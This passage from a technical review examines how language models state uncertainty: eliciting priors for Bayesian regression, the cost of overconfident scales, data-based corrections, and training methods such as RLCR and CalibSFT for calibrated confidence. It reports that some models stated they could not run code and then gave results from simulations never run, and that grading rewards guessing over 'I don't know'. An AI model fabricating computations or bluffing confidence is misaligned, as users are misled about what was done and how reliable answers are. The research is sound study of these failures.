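Disagreement among repeated answers is more informative than agreement. If the answers vary by more than the stated standard deviation, that standard deviation is too small. An analyst can allow for this by averaging the stated variances and adding the variance between the answers. This total never falls below the average stated variance, and in Zou and Liu's experiment its coverage stayed flat as the number of answers grew.

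### Comparing what a model states with what it does

If a model's stated prior gives a feature a strong effect, the model's predictions should depend on that feature. Capstick and colleagues tested this in GPT-3.5-turbo. They told the model to behave like a linear regression and gave it 25 random sets of feature values, but no data to learn from. They then fitted a regression to its predictions to recover the coefficients it had implicitly used. They did this five times for each of 100 descriptions of the task, which gave them a distribution of implied coefficients to compare with the stated prior.

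The distributions differed on all five medical datasets. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1, the difference ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The implied coefficients were often close to zero. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has the knowledge it states but can't use it when making predictions. Their comparison can't confirm this, because a mismatch doesn't show which distribution is wrong. A close match wouldn't prove knowledge either. If a model states N(0, 1) for every feature and its predictions imply coefficients scattered around zero, the two agree because neither contains information.

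Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used another method to infer beliefs from behaviour, called iterated learning, which comes from psychology. To find out what GPT-4 believes about men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, they picked a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again. They ran 100 such chains of 12 steps. If the model combines each age with its background belief according to Bayes' rule, the starting age gradually stops affecting the answers, and the final answers are distributed like that belief. An experimenter could compare their spread with the range the model gives when asked directly.

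This depends on the model being roughly Bayesian, and the coin experiment shows how the result can mislead if it isn't. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted 100 more, and its prediction set the chance of heads for the next ten. Most chains of these repeated rounds ended close to 0% or 100% heads. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior, and it matches the pattern in people, but it could also come from copying. If a model simply repeated the share of heads it had just seen, its chain would drift at random until ten flips came up all heads or all tails, and then stay there.

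A recovered belief should also predict the model's answers to new questions. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with GPT-4's judgments about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. The recovered prior predicted these judgments little better than a uniform prior, which contains no knowledge. For proteins that switch genes on, the correlation between predicted and actual judgments was 0.86 with the recovered prior and 0.85 with the uniform prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger with the recovered prior.

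Filbry and colleagues used the guessing game 20 Questions to compare a model's stated probabilities with those implied by its other answers. Suppose a model gives a penguin and a duck equal probability. For the question "Does it live somewhere cold?", it gives a yes 90% probability for the penguin and 30% for the duck, so a yes makes the penguin three times as likely as the duck. If a yes to "Is it black and white?" multiplies those odds by nine, they become 27 to 1, or 96% for the penguin. If the model then gives the penguin 70%, its probabilities are inconsistent, whether or not its facts about birds are right.

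Models that answered without reasoning drifted far from their own implied probabilities after a few questions. Reasoning reduced the gap for all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Such consistency means that the model updates its belief properly as evidence comes in, but the belief it started from could still be a default.

### How many data points is the answer worth?

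With known answers, an experimenter can measure how much information an estimate contains. If standardised features are uncorrelated, $n$ observations with a noise variance of $\sigma^2$ give an estimate whose expected squared error is about $\sigma^2/n$. A model's estimate with a typical error of $\delta$ is therefore as good as one from

$$n_{\text{worth}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

observations. A stated standard deviation $s$ counts as $\sigma^2/s^2$ observations in the regression, so comparing the two figures shows whether the model claims too much.

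On the California benchmark with artificial prices, Claude's and Gemini's estimates both had a typical error of 0.39. With a noise variance of 1, and ignoring the correlations between features, each model's estimates were about as informative as 7 observations. Claude's implied standard deviation of 0.41 corresponds to 6 observations. Gemini's 0.14 corresponds to 51, so Gemini overstated the information in its estimates more than sevenfold.

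For predictions, the experimenter can train the same regression on increasing amounts of data, with and without the model's prior, and measure how much less data it needs to reach the same accuracy with the prior. OpenEstimate's comparisons with five and 30 records are similar. Capstick and colleagues applied this test to detecting urinary tract infections in people with dementia, where a healthcare professional must analyse a urine sample to produce each label. With an elicited prior, the regression needed about 15 labels to reach its peak accuracy, which it reached 220 days earlier in the study than with an N(0, 1) prior. The language models could not have memorised the dataset because it was private.

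The measured benefit of an elicited prior depends heavily on what it is compared with, though. On the diabetes data with 20 observations, Claude's prior gave a prediction error 13% lower than N(0, 1), but less than 1% lower than a prior that was also centred on zero but took its width from the data. Most of the apparent benefit of Claude's knowledge therefore came from N(0, 1) being a weak baseline.

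### Questions with exactly known probabilities

A single outcome can't show whether a stated 70% was right, and even 100 outcomes leave a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using short memos, each generated from a template, for which the correct probabilities follow exactly from rules set by the researchers. An experimenter can then check each stated percentage against the correct one, as with the life tables in LifeEval.

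Fixed templates produce monotonous text, but more natural prose is hard to write because a stray phrase could change the correct probability. The benchmark also gives the model all the relevant facts, so it tests how well the model handles chance rather than whether it recognises a gap. An experimenter could adapt it by deleting a fact. Suppose a memo implies a 30% risk for one type of machine and a 70% risk for another, and both types are equally common. If the memo no longer mentions the type, the correct answer is 50%. A model that still answers 30% has made an unstated assumption that the machine is of the first type.

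In ProteinWorld, a similar environment by Filbry and colleagues, the model must identify one of eight invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt contains all the probabilities the model needs. Without reasoning, newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they calculated almost exactly the right probabilities in the simple version.

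The hard version can't be solved with a formula and requires a simulation. Models that couldn't run code correctly stated this, but then reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct probabilities once it had access to Python. A precise-looking percentage is therefore weak evidence of a calculation unless the user can see the code that produced it.

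### Replacing every stated scale with their average

The last test asks whether the differences between a model's stated scales contain any information. The experimenter keeps the model's estimates, replaces every stated standard deviation with their average, and checks whether the result gets worse. This requires a penalty that takes both the error $e$ and the scale $s$ into account. A standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the true value:

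$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) + \frac{e^2}{2s^2}$$

The first term rewards small scales, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the scale. The table applies this to five invented estimates. The last two columns use the same five scales in a different order.

| Invented estimate | Error | Stated scale | Penalty | Penalty with 0.4 for all | Reordered scale | Penalty |
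|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.88 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 2.53 | 0.4 | 2.53 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.81 |

Replacing the stated scales with their average of 0.4 raises the penalty from 0.26 to 0.75, so the scales contained useful information about which estimates were further off. For the reordered scales, the same replacement lowers the penalty from 1.81 to 0.75, so a user would be better off ignoring the differences between them. If a model always states the same scale, the replacement doesn't change the penalty.

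The test can mislead if a model ranks its estimates correctly by uncertainty but exaggerates the differences between them. Its smallest scales may then be so small that averaging the scales lowers the penalty, even though their order was informative. Comparing the stated order with random reorderings avoids this problem, because every order contains the same scales. The five scales in the table have 60 distinct orders, and the stated one has the lowest penalty, a result that a random order would match only one time in 60. A real test would need many more estimates, all in the same units.

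Zou and Liu's results for diabetes allow a rough version of this test. The 13% improvement over N(0, 1) came from a prior that used Claude's stated scales. In a separate experiment on the same data, they kept the elicited means but gave every coefficient a standard deviation of 0.3, and the improvement was again 13%. The two experiments used different random samples, and prediction error is a less sensitive measure than the penalty above. But on this dataset, the differences between the stated scales seem to have contributed almost nothing to the improvement.

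## What does a wrong stated uncertainty cost, and can data correct it?

In a Bayesian regression, the standard deviation a language model gives for its guess determines how much weight the guess gets relative to the data. If the standard deviation is too small, the estimate stays close to a wrong guess even when the data contradict it. If it is too large, the regression makes little use of a good guess.

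### How a stated scale sets the weight of a guess

Take a single coefficient. The model guesses $m$ with a stated scale $s$, and $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$ give the estimate $z$. The regression's final estimate is

$$\hat\beta = w\,m + (1-w)\,z, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n s^2}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the guess's error that remains in the final estimate. With 20 observations and a noise variance of 1, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 gives a weight of 1/1.2, or 83%, and a prior standard deviation of 1 gives 1/21, or about 5%. If the guess is off by 0.5, the narrower prior leaves an error of 0.42 and the wider one leaves 0.02.

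A small scale also has an advantage, because it dampens the noise in the data. If the guess is off by $\delta$, the expected squared error is

$$w^2\delta^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Without a prior, it is $\sigma^2/n$. Zou and Liu compare the two to find the sample size beyond which a wrong prior does worse than none:

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2 - 2s^2}$$

If $\delta^2$ is no larger than $2s^2$, the prior never does worse, so a guess can be off by up to 1.4 times its stated standard deviation without doing harm on average. The table shows typical errors with 20 observations and a noise variance of 1.

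| Stated standard deviation | Share of the guess's error kept | Typical error, guess off by 0.1 | Typical error, guess off by 0.5 | Guess off by 0.5 is worse than no prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.09 | 0.42 | beyond 4 observations |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.15 | 0.23 | beyond 14 observations |
| 1 | 5% | 0.21 | 0.21 | never |
| No prior | – | 0.22 | 0.22 | – |

With only four observations, an estimate from the data alone is typically off by 0.5, so a guess that is off by 0.5 does no harm. The harm starts when the data become more accurate than the guess, and it fades once there are enough observations to outweigh the guess.

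By the 1.4 rule, Claude Opus 4.7's scales were wide enough for its median error on three of the four benchmarks where Zou and Liu report coverage, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were wide enough only on diabetes. This check is rough because the rule assumes linear regression with uncorrelated features.

### Letting the data choose the scale

Zou and Liu's main correction keeps the model's guesses and discards its stated scales. It gives all the coefficients one standard deviation, chosen to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. For $p$ uncorrelated features, this data-calibrated scale is

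$$\hat s^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}(z_j - m_j)^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

The first term is the average squared gap between the estimates from the data and the model's guesses. Sampling noise would make this average $\sigma^2/n$ even if every guess were right, so the formula subtracts that amount. The result estimates the average squared error of the guesses.

With 20 observations and a noise variance of 1, noise contributes 0.05 to the average squared gap. If that average is 0.14, the scale is the square root of the remaining 0.09, or 0.3, and the guesses get a weight of 36%. If the average is 1.05, the scale is 1 and the weight is 5%. If the average is 0.05 or less, the scale is zero and the regression uses the guesses unchanged.

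Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, also keep the guesses but choose the overall strength of the prior by cross-validation, which means fitting the regression on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

With at least five uncorrelated features, the data-calibrated prior has a lower expected total squared error than using no prior, whatever the true coefficients are. It is not guaranteed to have a lower error than a prior centred on zero, such as N(0, 1).

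The calibrated scale is also a noisy estimate. Suppose the errors of eight guesses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. In about 18% of samples, the gaps would by chance be so small that the formula returns zero, and the regression would then treat the wrong guesses as certain.

This probably helps explain why the final ranges are too narrow. With 20 observations, Zou and Liu's 90% ranges for the coefficients contained the true value 33% to 71% of the time with the data-calibrated scale, 60% to 81% with the model's own scales, and 90% to 94% with N(0, 1). The correction protects predictions from a bad guess, but it doesn't make the ranges for individual coefficients reliable.

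### Mixing in a vague prior

A robust mixture combines the model's prior with a vague one and lets the data shift the weight between them. Medical statisticians use the method to borrow results from earlier trials. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, give the rule for updating the weight $\omega$ on the informative part:

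$$\frac{\omega_{\text{new}}}{1-\omega_{\text{new}}} = \frac{\omega}{1-\omega} \times \frac{f(\text{data} \mid \text{informative prior})}{f(\text{data} \mid \text{vague prior})}$$

The fraction on the right compares how probable each prior made the data. For example, a model guesses 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the vague prior is N(0, 1), and both priors start with a weight of 50%. The weight on the model's prior rises to 82% if 20 observations give an estimate of 0.5, and falls to 2% if they give −0.3.

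Making the vague prior much wider can leave most of the weight on the model's prior, even when the model's guess is wrong. If the vague prior had a standard deviation of 100, the estimate of −0.3 would leave a weight of 66% on the model's prior. This happens because the vague prior spreads its probability over so many absurd values that it gives almost none to the actual data. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox.

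The usual remedy is to give the vague component as much information as one observation, as N(0, 1) has when the noise variance is 1. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) found that such a mixture adapts faster when old and new data disagree. Ratta and colleagues show that a very wide component can also work if the analyst chooses its width and the starting weight together. So N(0, 1) is a useful fallback in a mixture, even though it is uninformative as a model's answer.

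Capstick and colleagues suggest using the same ratio, the Bayes factor, to choose between a model's prior and an uninformative one. A mixture averages the two, so it loses less when the data can't clearly distinguish them.

### What the corrections save when the guess is wrong

Zou and Liu measured the harm on their benchmark using ten sets of six random coefficients drawn from N(0, 0.36), so Claude's knowledge of the named features could not help. The outcome was binary, and the score was log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

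The table shows how much each version of Claude's prior added to the log-loss of a comparison prior, with 20 observations.

| Comparison prior | Its log-loss | Claude's own scales | Data-calibrated scale | Robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 0.25) | 0.624 | +0.101 | +0.029 | +0.008 |
| N(0, 1) | 0.630 | +0.095 | +0.023 | +0.010 |
| N(0, 4) | 0.657 | +0.068 | −0.004 | −0.003 |

Measured against N(0, 1), the data-calibrated scale cut the added loss from 0.095 to 0.023, and the mixture cut it to 0.010. With Claude's own scales, the total log-loss was 0.725, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

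In a smaller run of the same test, the prior with Claude's own scales was still harmful with 100 observations, adding 0.030, while the data-calibrated prior added almost nothing.

N(0, 1) is a demanding comparison because it is close to the distribution that produced the true coefficients. Against the wider N(0, 4), only the uncorrected prior did harm, and the small advantages of the other two could be due to chance. The four-fold reduction in harm therefore applies only to the comparison with N(0, 1).

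The mixture's final weight is a poor indicator of whether the guess was right. On the random coefficients, about 54% of the weight stayed on the model's part. In another experiment, Zou and Liu took good guesses for the diabetes data and reversed the signs of the four largest true effects. The mixture still put 98% of its weight on the model's part, and it predicted better than N(0, 1), which was far too wide for these data. A high weight means that the model's part fits better than the alternative, and a better width alone can cause that.

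### What they cost when the guess is good

On three benchmarks, the model's guess improved predictions. The table gives the typical prediction error with 20 observations, in standardised units.

| Centre and scale of the prior | California (artificial prices) | Diabetes | New York sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, N(0, 1) | 0.714 | 0.972 | 1.125 |
| Zero, one scale from the data | 0.730 | 0.852 | 1.074 |
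| Model's guess, its own scales | 0.691 | 0.846 | 1.011 |
| Model's guess, one scale from the data | 0.708 | 0.850 | 1.019 |
| Model's guess, separate scales from the data | 0.712 | 0.897 | 1.050 |

The model's own scales gave 0.5% to 2.5% lower prediction error than the data-calibrated one. That is a small loss in accuracy for protection against bad guesses. On the random coefficients, the uncorrected prior raised log-loss by 15% and the calibrated one by about 4%. If the log-loss and prediction-error percentages were comparable, calibration would be worthwhile when roughly one guess in ten was as bad as the random coefficients.

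The model's prior helped only modestly, even with its own scales. Compared with the best zero-centred prior, it lowered the error by 5.8% for New York, 3.2% for California and 0.8% for diabetes, though the diabetes gain could be due to chance. The California gain disappeared by 35 observations and the New York gain by 100.

With real California prices, the best zero-centred prior had an average error of 1.726, compared with about 2.16 for Claude's prior. A few extreme houses caused most of that difference. Among houses within the range of the training data, Claude's prior was slightly better.

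### Individual scales or a sensible average?

Unlike the data-calibrated scale, the model's own scales vary between coefficients, and their average size doesn't depend on 20 noisy observations. Either difference could explain their small advantage.

Estimating a separate scale for each coefficient from the data never helped significantly when the prior was centred on the model's guess. This shows that 20 observations are too few to determine eight or ten scales, but not whether the differences between the model's scales are informative.

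For diabetes, a constant scale of 0.3 matched the 13% improvement over N(0, 1) that Claude's own scales had achieved, which suggests that Claude's scales helped because their average size was sensible. The comparison with the data-calibrated scale is less clear, because the constant did 1.6% worse than that scale while Claude's own scales did 0.5% better. Average size probably can't explain this gap. Calibrating on the data gave an average scale of about 0.2, so the constant of 0.3 was probably too wide, and Claude's scales were wider still, at roughly 0.5. Claude's scales may have done better because the differences between them were informative, or because the two experiments used different samples.

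The reasons models give suggest that some of their standard deviations are rough conventions. Riegler and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude both proposed a prior with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the effect of being male on heart disease. ChatGPT derived its standard deviation from published odds ratios and added a safety margin, while Claude described 0.3 as moderate uncertainty. The data suggested a considerably larger effect. All three models in the study assigned more confidence (60% to 65%) to their narrower set of priors than to their wider one, although the narrower priors often fitted the data worse.

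Langseth and colleagues tested individual scales more directly, using the spread of 50 repeated answers instead of stated standard deviations. They tested each prior's predictions on a different population from the training data, such as older housing when the training data covered newer housing. On Boston house prices, the prior with individual scales lowered the squared error by 7.4%, while the one with equal scales raised it by 0.2%. On cancer mortality, equal scales did better, lowering the error by 2.4%, compared with 1.1% for individual scales.

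They conclude that the models' relative confidence was useful for housing and misleading for cancer. But in both comparisons, the two priors also used guesses from different models. For housing, the version with equal scales used Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses and the version with individual scales used Claude Opus 4.5's, so better guesses could explain the result. On a diabetes screening dataset, both versions used Claude's guesses, and log-loss improved by 3.4% with equal scales and 3.5% with individual ones.

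The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the individual scales are informative. Zou and Liu could test this on their recorded answers by replacing each stated scale with the average of all the stated scales.

### Eighteen datasets chosen by a rule

To avoid favouring benchmarks where the method works, Zou and Liu wrote down a selection rule before retrieving any new data. The rule picked six public datasets, and a later extension added 12 more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied the priors.

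With 20 observations, the model's best guess, used with its own scales, did 1.7% to 7.4% better than the best zero-centred prior for each dataset on six of the 18 problems, and 8.8% to 57% worse on four. The other eight results were between 1.2% better and 3.7% worse. The comparison is strict because an analyst wouldn't know in advance which zero-centred prior would do best.

Two of the four failures were the synthetic datasets with misleading descriptions. The other two were a dataset on air quality and one on voting.

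Calibrating the scale with data reduced the largest losses but did not improve the typical result. By the published figures, the calibrated scale beat the model's own scales on nine of the 18 problems and did worse on the other nine. The largest loss relative to the best zero-centred prior was 57% with the model's own scales and 8.5% with the calibrated scale. The average loss was 4.8% with the model's own scales and 0.9% with the calibrated scale. Without the pollen data, which caused the 57% loss, the averages are 1.7% and 0.8%.

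### Why the rule for detecting bad priors failed

Zou and Liu also tested a rule for deciding when to trust the model. The rule first fits a regression with an N(0, 1) prior. It then switches to the model's prior if the model's guesses are closer to the fitted coefficients than zeros are, and otherwise keeps N(0, 1). On the random coefficients, the rule correctly rejected Claude's prior in 91% of samples.

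The rule relied on a harmful prior in every sample from the air quality data and in most samples from the voting data. In the air quality data, two features almost determine the outcome, so the true coefficients are large. As Zou and Liu explain, a guess can then be far from the true coefficient and still be closer to it than zero is.

Another weakness of the rule is that it checks the guesses but not their stated scales. If the true coefficient is 1 and the model guesses 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the guess passes because it is twice as close to the truth as zero is. With 20 observations and a noise variance of 1, the regression estimate then keeps 83% of the guess's error and is 0.42 too low on average. With a N(0, 1) prior, the guess is worse but the estimate is only 0.05 too low. Consistent with this, replacing the model's scales with the data-calibrated one reduced the loss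 on the air quality data from 17.5% to 4.3%.

The rule's worst mistake was rejecting a useful prior. On the BNG_pharynx dataset, it rejected the model's prior in nearly every sample, although that prior predicted 12.6% better than N(0, 1). This left the rule 13.9% worse than the best available option. The robust mixture, which doesn't accept or reject the prior outright, was at most 7.5% worse than the best option on any external dataset.

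Langseth and colleagues also found that data are better at limiting the harm from a bad prior than at identifying the best one. They compared 48 combinations of model and prior for each dataset. For Boston house prices, the combinations ranged from 2.3% worse to 11.2% better than a zero-centred prior, and cross-validation picked one that was 2.7% better. For a census dataset with about 27,000 training rows, cross-validation reduced the influence of the models' priors almost to zero.

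## Can training make stated uncertainty follow knowledge?

Correcting a model's stated confidence with data doesn't change the model, so its confidence will be wrong in the same way on the next question. Training could change the confidence the model states, but the usual training does little to reward answers like "I don't know."

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute models' guessing to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training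 methods, which favours models that guess.

Having a model abstain from some questions can reduce its errors but make it look worse when judged by accuracy alone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had Gemini 3 Pro answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Their figures imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%.

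They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and an answer that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average.

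Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers isn't enough, though. When the researchers put an equivalent rule in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more at higher thresholds. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

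*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward during training for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that no incentive can fix the problem. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only continues patterns in text and has no internal record of what it doesn't know. They recommend an external program that checks each claim against a structured body of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. That can work where the facts cover the question. But their view of the model's internals conflicts with the results of the probes described earlier, which predicted from a model's activations whether its answers would be right.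 And even if a model only continues patterns in text, training can make it more likely to write "I don't know."

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer as causes but don't separate them in an experiment.

### A reward for honest percentages

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning tasks, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence $c$ as well and use the reward

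$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest when the stated confidence equals $p$. The table shows this for two answers.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average, 30% likely to be right | Average, 80% likely to be right |
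|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | **0.09** | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | −0.16 | **0.64** |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Under RLCR, a model that states its true probability $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $p^2$, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that accurately states 30% would receive 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, and it could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%, for a reward of 0. RLCR's incentive to state accurate probabilities is weak for small errors, however, since stating 40% when the true probability is 30% lowers the average reward by only 0.01.

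Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. After ordinary training, it got 63% right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same calibration error and AUROC. With RLCR, accuracy was 62%, the calibration error was 0.03 and the AUROC was 0.69.

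The benefit also appeared on six other tests, including two of factual recall, where the prompt gives no sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Across the six, RLCR gave an average AUROC of 0.68 and an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.50 and 0.46 for ordinary training. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

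Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis. In mathematics, the RLCR model's percentages still did not reflect all the available information. Their AUROC was 0.67, while a separate model trained to judge the ordinarily trained model's answers reached 0.78.

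### Confidence values that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce responses that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a mathematics training set. Like the released models that favour a few round percentages, these models used a handful of high confidence values for both right and wrong answers. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

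Wang and colleagues prove that a rarely stated value receives almost no learning signal. For the confidence value $c_i$, the signal is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states this value, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it and $J$ is the model's average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 98% of its responses and 30% in the rest. The signal towards the correct value is then 0.007. If the model stated the two values equally often, the signal would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. In practice, training estimates this signal from a few samples. With eight responses per question, 85% of the groups would not contain a single 30%.

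After training with RLCR, Qwen3-8B still used only a few confidence values. Between MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath test, its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%. The training had mostly corrected the overall level of confidence.

They also report that AUROC did not improve during this training run. But on eight mathematics benchmarks, average AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model. The concentration on a few values therefore seems to limit how much discrimination a model learns, but not to prevent it.

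### Teaching low confidence first

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce written examples, so it can practise values that it would rarely produce unprompted. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program calculates the share of right answers, $q$.
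2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between $q$ and its own result $z$. If 10 of the 50 responses are right, $q$ is 0.2, so the right ones get a target of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1.
3. The researchers draw equally many responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to write the target confidence after every response, but it learns reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

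In the example, the average target is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, which equals the success rate. Drawing the same number of responses for each target changes this average, but Wang and colleagues report that calibration stayed about the same.

They trained on mathematics, then tested the method on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B.

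| Training | Maths: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | General: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 44% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT alone | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

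Starting from CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for RLCR and four similar methods. On the general benchmarks, the gain was mostly in calibration. AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose there by an average of about 0.03 across the five methods, compared with 0.07 in mathematics. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error on the general benchmarks but made discrimination worse than in the untrained model.

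With both stages, mean confidence also tracked test difficulty more closely. For RLCR, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across the mathematics tests and from 0.51 to 0.73 across the others.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

A lack of low-confidence examples also explains why a preregistered experiment by Cacioli failed. It used supervised fine-tuning alone on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set its target confidence, between 5% and 95%. As planned, Cacioli kept only the questions where the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. This removed 893 questions, most of them with a target of 5%.

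The remaining targets were nearly all high, so the model had no examples of when to state low confidence. Its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The experiment ended there, as the plan required.

In an unplanned analysis, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions and reached an AUROC of 0.77. A control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.50, so the gain depended on the right targets and not just on practice with the format. But the trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, each about half the time. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. A user could read the two numbers as 22% and 77%, but couldn't use them to rank the answers within either group.

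Accuracy fell again, by 7.5 points. The false answers in the training data can't be the whole reason, because accuracy fell just as much with the filtered data, which contained none. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

The targets are based on how many of the model's answers are correct, although Cacioli describes them as a measure of the model's consistency with itself. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent but would get a target of 5%. The method therefore needs questions with known answers, as RLCR and CalibSFT do.

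### Training standard deviations and ranges

These experiments all train models with at most about 8 billion parameters to give percentages on questions with checkable answers. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies similar rewards to forecasts, whose answers become known later, but the model still states the probability of an event. Two projects from 2026 train a signal of uncertainty for numerical estimates, but the model doesn't state that uncertainty itself.

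In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to estimate a meal's carbohydrates or a product's price from a description. In one version, the reward shrinks smoothly as the error grows, so an estimate 7.5 grams off receives about 75% of the maximum and one 30 grams off receives almost nothing. A second network, the critic, learns to predict this reward, and its prediction serves as the confidence score. These scores ranked estimates by their errors better than the models' stated confidence did. Like a probe, however, the critic doesn't help someone who sees only the model's answer.

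Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, train the spread of repeated answers. For $K$ predictions $p_k$ of a true value $y$, they reward the whole set with

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|p_k-y| \;+\; \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|p_k-p_l|$$

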